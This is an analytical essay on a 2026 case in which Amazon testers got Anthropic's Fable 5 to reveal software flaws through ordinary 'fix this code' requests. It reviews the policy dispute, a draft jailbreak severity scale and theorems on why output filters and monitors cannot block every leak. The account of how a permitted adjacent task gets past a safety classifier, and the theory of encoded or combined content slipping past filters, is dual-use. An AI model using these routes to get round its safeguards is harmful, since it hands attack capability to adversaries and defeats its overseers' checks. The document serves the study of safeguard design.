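One case can't show how often such leaks happen. The public accounts don't include how many programs the researchers tested, how many other requests they tried first, or how often the successful request worked. The case also became famous because of the government's reaction, so it may not be typical. Many similar exchanges may have passed unnoticed, and most may have helped people repair their own software.

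### The government's case

Sacks argued that the technique defeated the guardrails separating a consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to the summary of his post in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he thought a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious. He also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In his letter, Lutnick gave the further reason that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

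There is a reasonable precautionary argument for the export control. Officials knew that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, that a very simple request had got past one safeguard within days of release, and that Anthropic didn't intend to pause. They couldn't quickly find out how much else the request would unlock. If it worked on unknown flaws in widely used software, attackers could have gained a lot before anyone finished a careful study. An earlier Mythos model had already written working exploits from Firefox patches within hours.

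The argument is weaker as a defense of what the government did. Amazon's test, as Moussouris describes it, gave no example of the technique finding an unknown flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told the White House other available models could easily do the same, but that officials still maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. They have not published evidence for this. An official told Axios that other models didn't raise the same concern because they fell below the level of Mythos. That is a reason to worry about the model in general, but it doesn't show that this technique gave access to the model's strongest abilities.

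The suspicion of Chinese access is even harder to assess. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan adds that the basis for this was unclear. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If a foreign group had obtained Mythos by some other route, that would be a serious security failure, but filtering Fable 5's answers wouldn't have prevented it.

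In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding seems at odds with an emergency suspension, but safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, and officials may not have had CAISI's results on June 12. The description of CAISI's findings also comes from Anthropic.

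*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded in late June that the flaw's severity "remains contested". It recommended that the government set up a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other models and match the response to the risk. In the Fable 5 case, much of that work happened after the model had gone offline.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

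Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but called the result a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work. In its view, the technique had only got through requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors.

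This plausibly describes the repairs, but it fits the rest of the evidence less well. When Anthropic explained its classifiers, it used finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, one that could serve either defense or attack. The exploit demonstration was more sensitive still. Anthropic answers that weaker models could produce the same demonstration, so Fable 5 had revealed nothing new. That bears on how useful the information was to an attacker, but the model had still done a kind of work that its rules treated as high-risk.

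In her article, Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She argued that defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why a fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. Yet she also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the request and the second is about the researchers' purpose. The researchers wanted information that Fable 5 had refused to give, and they got it through a request that an honest programmer might make every day.

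The usual definition of a jailbreak fits poorly here because "fix this code" disguises nothing. CNAS nonetheless calls the Amazon finding a jailbreak, as the administration did. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak and that the test was "an engineered scenario, with fake code". That overstates how much of the code was fake, since Moussouris describes real open-source programs as well as invented ones.

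Amazon's public position is more careful than either side's. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important aim was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She welcomed Fable 5's return and said that Amazon's testers had helped improve its protections, but she didn't say whether the original technique had allowed research of that depth. Her standard is still useful because it depends on what an attacker could do with the model, which avoids the argument over what to call the request.

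### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

The figure measures how often the classifier stops this particular technique. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made, what code it used or how far it varied the wording. Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure how often a user can find a flaw through some other allowed task.

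A small calculation shows the difference. Let *b* be the probability that the classifier blocks the reported technique, and suppose that one other allowed task would reveal the same flaw. Let *c* be the probability that the safeguards block that other task. If the two outcomes are independent, a user who tries both gets at least one answer with probability

1 − *bc*.

Suppose *b* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The user succeeds 50.5% of the time. Blocking the reported technique perfectly would reduce this only to 50%, because almost all of the remaining leakage comes through the other task. The real value of *c* is unknown, and so is the number of tasks that could reveal a given flaw. To estimate total leakage, Anthropic would have to test a broad range of allowed tasks and check what each answer revealed.

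There is some evidence that other routes remained. When outside testers later examined Fable 5.1, most of their candidate breaks were defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allowed. The new classifier could work as intended on Amazon's technique and still have no effect on those requests.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8 does so when it receives a blocked request, the user still learns where the flaws are. Blocking Fable 5's answer helps only when Fable 5 would find a flaw that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Amazon's report apparently contained no such flaw. The classifier may be much more useful on harder code, but the 99% figure doesn't show this.

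Before the models returned, Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix are parts of the same job, so a model that can't do the first will be worse at the others. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, which counts against the strongest reading of her prediction. But Opus 4.8 could still find the flaws in the report, and Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

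Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because a classifier that reads only the exchange can't tell a maintainer from an attacker. Herzog thought the tradeoff was worthwhile and described the result as a very capable model that gave adversaries no significant new security abilities. Anthropic's announcement showed how well the block worked on one technique but gave no figure for the increase in false alarms, so users couldn't tell how much ordinary work it interrupted.

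## Comparisons with existing tools: how much the revealed information adds

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 interrupts some honest programmers. These interruptions are justified only if the blocked answers would have given attackers information they couldn't find elsewhere. The seriousness of a leak therefore depends on what the same person could have done without the model's answer.

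Capability gain is the difference that the answer makes. Let *T* stand for the tools and sources an attacker already has, and *A* for the answer. For one attacker attempting one harmful task,

gain = P(success | *T* and *A*) − P(success | *T*).

If a free scanner would have found the same flaw, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the gain is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. The gain also depends on the attacker, since knowing where a flaw is helps more if they can write an exploit. It shrinks over time as *T* grows.

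### Anthropic's repeat tests

After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same flaws, and it names three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. It says that every model it tested could also produce the report's single exploit demonstration, and it names eight: those three, GPT-5.4, and four more Claude models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

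Anthropic had an interest in this result because it supported the company's position that the finding was minor. Anthropic didn't publish its prompts or the number of attempts, and it didn't say whether the other models had their usual safeguards on. The safeguards matter because a model that can find a flaw may still refuse to. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison while Amazon's report is unpublished.

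The result is still plausible, because Amazon used only known and planted flaws. Their locations were of very little use to an attacker, regardless of what other models could do. But working attack code for a known flaw isn't always public, so the exploit demonstration could have been more useful, and the comparison with other models is informative for that part of the report.

Five of the eight named models are Anthropic's own. If a company may count its own products as existing tools, it can lower the rated severity of a future leak by first releasing a slightly weaker model that leaks the same thing. Here the conclusion doesn't depend on the Claude models, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 did as well on both parts.

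The repeat tests also don't show whether "fix this code" would reveal harder flaws. To test that, Anthropic would need to give Fable 5 code with flaws that only it can find, ask it to fix the code, and check whether it repaired those flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it hasn't described a test of this kind.

### A draft scale for severity

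In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to give companies and governments a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

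Assessors score a technique on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
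| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a level, with one exception. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Writing *g*, *b*, *e* and *d* for the four scores in the table's order,

level = 0 if *g* = 0; otherwise, level = band(*g* + *b* + *e* + *d*),

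where "band" converts the total into one of the levels.

Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic suggests several reasons to raise it. A technique might have produced one very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if it rarely works. It might be more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. Or it might exploit a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to block. This last reason could often apply to leaks through adjacent tasks, since repairing code is a basic ability that nobody wants to remove.

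*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through a text field, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

If Anthropic's repeat tests are right, "fix this code" would also rate CJS-0. It would get the full score for discoverability, since the press has printed the words, but that score wouldn't count because the capability gain would be zero. Two honest assessors who disagree slightly about what existing tools can do could therefore report very different levels of danger. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a technique scores 4 on the other three. It rates CJS-0 if its capability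 gain is zero, but its total is 13 out of 16 if the gain is one.

The scale also applies only to jailbreaks. If a company decides that its rules permitted a request, nobody has to score what the answer revealed. Anthropic decided this about the candidate jailbreaks that outside testers found in Fable 5.1.

### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate the role of existing tools. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, and attackers could use it to steal data or install ransomware. It received the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. The makers of Log4j released a patch in December 2021.

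Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which a user jailbreaks a model to make it identify Log4Shell. Two versions are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large. A third version is set today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Although the model does the same thing in this version, the gain is zero and the finding drops to CJS-0.

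The zero means that the model's answer adds nothing to what a scanner provides. Log4Shell is still dangerous to a company that never installed the patch, and an attacker with a scanner can find out that it is exposed.

The example leaves out the patch gap, when some tools can't yet recognize the flaw. During this gap, a model's answer might still save an attacker time, but less each day. A rating given then would need a date, and would need revising as other tools began to recognize the flaw.

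### Rising baselines and small gains

A comparison with existing tools gets easier to pass as those tools improve. An ability that is advanced today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Anthropic's rule on which flaws Fable 5 may look for also loosens as other widely available models improve, because it depends on what those models can find.

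This becomes a problem when several companies use the same reasoning. Suppose two companies each have a model that can find a certain flaw, and no other tool can find it. Each can truthfully say that blocking its own model would achieve nothing, since attackers would use the other one. Each leak therefore counts as adding nothing in the comparison, even though attackers would be unable to find the flaw if both companies blocked their models.

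Small gains can also accumulate. If an attack takes an expert 100 hours and ten successive leaks each cut the remaining time by 10%, the attack ends up taking about 35 hours. Yet each leak looks minor when compared with what was available just before it. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a score when a jailbreak combines with other open findings, but that doesn't cover gradual growth in what everyone can already do.

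A single company can use the comparison to decide what to block. Without it, the company would have to treat a textbook exercise as a serious leak. Blocking information that attackers can easily get elsewhere deprives the company's honest users of it and protects nobody. Anthropic argues that when many available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep two baselines, one for the tools available now and one for those available at a fixed earlier date. The current baseline shows whether blocking would help today, and the fixed one shows how much the danger has grown. Companies haven't settled on a method, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline "an open question" and suggests that shared practices across the industry might help.

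A model can also make attacks more common without making anything new possible. Experts can work backward from a patch by hand, but Pu and colleagues' system cost only a few dollars per flaw, so one person can work through hundreds of patches. The draft scale partly allows for this because, by Mitchell's account, a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or money that a harmful task needs. But once several cheap models can do the work, the technique no longer saves anything over existing tools, and the score returns to zero. The score for ease of weaponization can't make up for that, since it counts only when there is some gain.

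How much an attacker saves also depends on what the model can access. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on a model that controls a company's live systems. The article draws on the history of CVSS, which rates a flaw without accounting for whether anyone is attacking it or whether the affected machine is exposed. It cites research finding that organizations that chose repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. For jailbreaks too, a severity score is useful for discussing a finding but is a poor guide to what to fix first.

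### Who decides the score

A scale whose result depends so heavily on one judgment needs a trusted assessor. Resilient Cyber doubts that a scale maintained by the companies it rates would be credible, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the objection to a company-maintained scale holds even if OWASP isn't the right alternative.

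People who report jailbreaks have run into the same problem. Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

CNAS recommended a government process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would judge each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and extended independent work by the model, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain the technique. CNAS accepts the counterfactual test, since it also gives low ratings to abilities that are already available, but the assessment would continue even if a jailbreak added nothing new. The tests it proposes on other companies'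 models could also reveal when two companies are each excusing themselves by pointing to the other.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, but it isn't clear whether the proposal grew out of the July draft, which Anthropic's website still called an early version late that month. A common scale from the Forum would be less confusing than a separate one for each company. It would do less to solve the credibility problem, because the Forum's members are AI companies.

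### Having information and being able to use it

Anthropic's tests compared models with one another. A more direct way to measure capability gain is to compare what people can do with access to a model with what others can do using only the existing sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

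The trial included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, of whom 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows what novices could do when no filter blocked the models' answers.

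The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The formula for capability gain therefore gives an estimate of minus 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The participants with models did get further before failing. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that they lowered success, to 2.62.

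The failures had to do with both the models' answers and the people using them. On a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

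The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect on completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to software. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the main protection for the public was the difficulty of the physical laboratory work that people still had to do after getting an answer. A leaked software flaw may leave people much less to do, because a model can often do the next step itself, as Mythos Preview did when it turned Firefox patches into working exploits.

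The age of the models is the other reason for caution. The trial ended in August 2025, and most of it used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models have improved quickly since then, at least in security work. Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any model in the trial, triggered few of the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested, while Mythos Preview, released a few months later, triggered most of them. Better models might correct the bad advice that held participants back in the DNA task, though they would help less with unsteady hands. People have also had more practice using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Because every participant was a novice, the trial also didn't measure how much models help experts, which is the kind of help that scores highest on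 Anthropic's scale.

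## Mathematical proofs about the limits of filtering

Results from trials like the one by Hong and colleagues become outdated quickly because they depend on which models and people were tested. A mathematical proof can cover every possible filter and stays valid as models change, but it applies only where its assumptions hold.

### How many bits a repair gives away

Information theory measures what an answer conveys by how far it narrows down the possibilities. Each halving counts as one *bit*. Suppose that one of a program's 256 functions has a flaw, and that the user has no reason to suspect any function more than another. An answer that names the flawed function takes the user from 256 possibilities to one, which is eight halvings:

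log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

Now suppose the model refuses to name the function but agrees to repair the program, and its repair correctly changes only that function. The user compares the two versions and sees which function changed. This again narrows 256 possibilities to one, so the repair conveys the same 8 bits as the refused answer would have.

A repair that changes more functions conveys less. If the model changes 16, and each of them looks equally likely to have contained the flaw, the user still has 16 suspects. The repair has then conveyed log₂(256/16) = 4 bits. In general, a correct repair that changes *k* equally suspect functions conveys

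8 − log₂ *k* bits,

which reaches zero only when the model changes all 256. A correct, narrow repair therefore can't hide the flaw's location. A better filter would make no difference, because a filter can only release the repair or withhold it.

The 15 needless edits would make more work for an honest maintainer, though, and would barely slow an attacker who can run the program and test each candidate.

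The number of bits revealed also depends on what the user already knows. Amazon's researchers knew where the flaws in their test code were, so they learned nothing new about the locations from Fable 5's repairs. Someone who didn't know could have learned several bits from the same repairs. Bits measure only how much a reader learns, not how dangerous the information is, since the location of a harmless bug can take as many bits as the location of a critical one.

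### The price of limiting leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, build a measure of safety on this idea. They are concerned with attackers who don't need the model to produce any particular forbidden text, and who succeed if they can work out a forbidden answer from whatever the model does tell them. Let *p* be the probability that such an attacker gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and *q* the probability afterward. The "impermissible information leakage", in bits, is

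leakage = *q* log₂(*q* / *p*).

The ratio *q*/*p* is 9 for both a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but only the second leaves the attacker nearly sure. Multiplying by *q* gives the second rise more weight.

For the narrow repair, *p* is 1/256 and *q* is 1, so the leakage is 8 bits, as before. For the repair that changes 16 functions, *q* is 1/16 and the leakage is only 0.25 bits. This is lower than the earlier figure of 4 bits because it includes only the correct answer, not everything the user learned about all 16 suspects. The lower figure suits an attacker with a single guess, who would still be wrong 15 times out of 16, but it greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can test every suspect.

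With a measure in hand, a company could set a ceiling, ε, on the expected leakage. One way to stay under it is to answer at random. Let *L* be the largest expected leakage from any single request. The company releases the model's answer with probability

*t* = min(ε / *L*, 1)

and otherwise sends an empty reply. Since *t* is the same for every request, an empty reply gives nothing away. In the example, *L* is 8 bits, so a ceiling of 1 bit means releasing one repair in eight. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected benefit to honest users falls in the same proportion. The maintainer loses seven repairs in eight as well.

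Repeated requests increase the leakage. The paper's bound on the total leakage from *k* requests is *k*ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another, which is zero in this example. Someone who asks for the same repair ten times gets it at least once with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The expected leakage is then 5.9 bits, well above the 1 bit that the company meant to allow. To guarantee by this bound that ten requests leak at most 1 bit in total, the company could release only one repair in 80.

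The paper's most general theorem limits how much any filtering method can help honest users such as the maintainer, even if the method is more sophisticated than random refusal. If a method stays within the ceiling, an honest user's information gain is at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the attacker's question were settled. The second is how much the model's answer raises confidence in harmless answers to the attacker's question.

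Knowing where the flaw is would tell someone who wants a recipe nothing about the recipe, so the bound allows them to learn a lot. But a maintainer who wants to know where the flaw is has the same question as the attacker. Knowing the location would answer it completely, and a correct repair doesn't make any wrong location look likelier. Both extra amounts are therefore zero, and the maintainer can learn no more than ε. Maintainers also want working code, and the bound allows them to learn whatever they would still need to know after learning the location. However, a narrow repair can't provide that information without also revealing the location.

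This measure covers substitution, inference and combination because it compares what a reader believes before and after any number of answers. It does not specify the actual numbers. To apply it, a company would have to list the dangerous questions in advance and estimate what attackers already believe, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a program with 256 functions.

### Readers with outside knowledge

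People who publish statistics faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1977, Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can guarantee this.

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark alone reveals little about her height and the average alone reveals nothing, but together they give it exactly, even if she isn't in the database.

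The general proof works in much the same way. To be useful, a database must tell its readers something they couldn't have predicted. Call this *w*, and let *y* be a secret about somebody, written as a string of zeros and ones. Anyone who knows both can distill from *w* a random-looking string *r* of the same length as *y*, and then form

*z* = *y* ⊕ *r*,

where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. On its own, *z* looks like noise. But a reader who has *z* and gets *w* from the database can recompute *r* and recover *y*. Dwork extends the argument to databases that add some random error to their answers. So under fairly mild conditions, every useful release has some piece of outside knowledge that is harmless alone and almost always exposes the secret in combination.

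Few people are likely to come across exactly the right *z*. Dwork and Naor (2010) call their adversary "arguably contrived" in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. They conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", but warn against abandoning efforts to limit disclosure.

Encryption can meet a standard very like the one Dalenius proposed, because the recipient of an encrypted message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A database can have both honest and dishonest readers, but Dwork notes that "there is no decryption key to set them apart". Similarly, when a maintainer and an attacker can ask for the same repair, the request doesn't show which of them is asking. Vetting users tries to distinguish them with information from outside the conversation.

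The theorem is about databases, so it applies to AI models only by analogy. The analogous case is inference, where a reader combines an answer with other information. The theorem doesn't show how often readers have the other information they need. With software they often do, because they need only the old version of the file, which an attacker may already have installed.

Dwork replaced the impossible standard with differential privacy, which guarantees that any disclosure is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's record is in the database. This can work because useful statistics usually depend very little on any single record. It seems unlikely to work for a narrow repair, because the repair's useful content depends entirely on a single function.

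### Deciding what a program will do

A company that wants to filter dangerous answers must also be able to recognize them. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues argue that this recognition is impossible in general for answers that contain programs. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a file. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

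Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program deletes a file. If one could, then for any program *A*, we could write a new program that runs *A* without touching any files and then deletes one. The new program would delete a file exactly when *A* finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program finishes, contradicting Turing's proof.

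The same reasoning applies to a filter meant to allow harmless tidying of code but block repairs of real flaws. It would have to decide whether the old version does something unsafe on some input that the new version handles safely, which no algorithm can always do correctly.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states when a perfect filter exists. Its *guard* is a program that takes a request and an answer and either blocks the answer or passes it. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden answer, and *exact* if it also passes every permitted one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard can block everything. A *policy* is a set of forbidden answers, and it is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem states that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists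 if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. They try every request, with every possible outcome of the model's random choices, until the model produces that text, which it eventually will because it can produce any text. They then give the guard the text and the request that led to it. The guard's verdict is always right, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

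If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. For the same reason, a sound guard for an undecidable policy must block infinitely many permitted texts. Using a more capable model as the guard doesn't remove this limit. Neither does letting the guard make random choices, since any such guard is wrong half the time or more on at least one text. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can always tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound, although people can still prove that particular guards are.

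Many useful policies are decidable. A simple program can check an answer for banned phrases exactly. A guard can also determine what a program does by running it, if the program is certain to finish within a known number of steps. Even a limit on the length of answers is enough in principle, because it leaves only finitely many possible texts, and a guard could check each answer against a complete list of the forbidden ones. Real models have such limits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Glukhov and colleagues concede a similar point about Rice's theorem, which assumes computers with unlimited memory.

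These concessions help less than they seem to. There are far too many possible answers of a few thousand words for anyone to list. And if the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no general method can produce a correct guard for every length limit. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection, where checking what a program does has remained hard in practice even though real computers are finite.

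For a leak by substitution, however, the main problem is what the policy permits, rather than undecidability. "Block every answer that changes code" is a decidable policy that a very simple guard could enforce exactly, but it would block every repair. If the policy permits repairs, an exact guard has to pass the repair that conveys 8 bits, so the user still learns where the flaw is.

Amer and colleagues analyze only single answers, not combined ones, so their theorem covers substitution only where the policy forbids the text in question. They touch on inference by imagining a reader who carries out any instructions flawlessly, with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm can decide which messages would lead such a reader to do harm, but they add that this is "not a theorem about persuasion", because people don't follow instructions that way.

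### Watching actions instead of text

Exact control is easier for someone who can watch what a program does. Amer and colleagues define a *monitor* as something that observes each action of a running program and can stop the program before the next one. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break the rules. If the rules are just a list of forbidden actions, the monitor only has to check whether the program's next action is on the list and, if it is, stop the program.

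The monitor can therefore prevent a harm that no guard can always detect in advance. A guard has to determine from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file, while the monitor only has to recognize the delete command when the program issues it. The monitor works only if the company can list the harmful actions and every action passes through the monitor.

That is a good reason for a company to control the actions of AI agents that run commands on machines it can supervise. Such control doesn't help much with a leaked flaw, because the attack happens later, on a computer the company can't observe. To keep a text from reaching a reader, the monitor has to judge the text before it is delivered. Amer and colleagues prove that this is as hard for the monitor as it was for the guard.

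### Content that a filter can't recognize

Sometimes an answer contains harmful content in a form that the filter can't read. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about this, assuming that a model can transform its output in any reversible way a user describes, and that any transformed version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can recover the original. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the output and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse must either forbid everything or permit everything.

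Unlike Rice's theorem, this result holds for answers of limited length. But it doesn't directly apply to a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because the request may show what transformation the user asked for.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that the user and the model share any secret. They assume instead that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of computing, even with many processors. The best-known version asks for

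*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means starting with *r*, squaring it *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The puzzle's maker chose *n* by multiplying two large prime numbers, and knowing these allows a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the *t* squarings one after another.

Assuming such puzzles exist, Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. Their theorem about answers applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast, and a way of measuring harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from harmless ones, because the harm emerges only after more computation than the filter can perform. Amer and colleagues relate this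 to their own theorem by noting that an exact guard may exist but take too long to run.

The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that an output filter can't be relied on if it has less computing power than whoever uses the output. A similar imbalance exists in practice, because a classifier has to decide while the user waits, but an attacker can study the answer for weeks.

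The theorems show only that such models can exist, and the 2025 version acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed like a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They also concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. The theorem about requests assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, which need not be true when a company filters its own model.

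These results about unreadable content are more relevant to jailbreaks than to adjacent tasks, since a repair conceals nothing. The work on time-lock puzzles is relevant to inference, though in an artificial form, because it concerns what a reader can extract from an answer by doing more work than the filter can. It leaves open whether ordinary answers also contain information that takes this much work to extract, and it doesn't cover combination.

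### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues treat combination separately in the 2023 paper. A complex text *w* consists of simpler expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that determines how they fit together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ).

The filter may forbid *w* but permit each of its parts. In that case, even an exact guard that checks one text at a time would pass them all.

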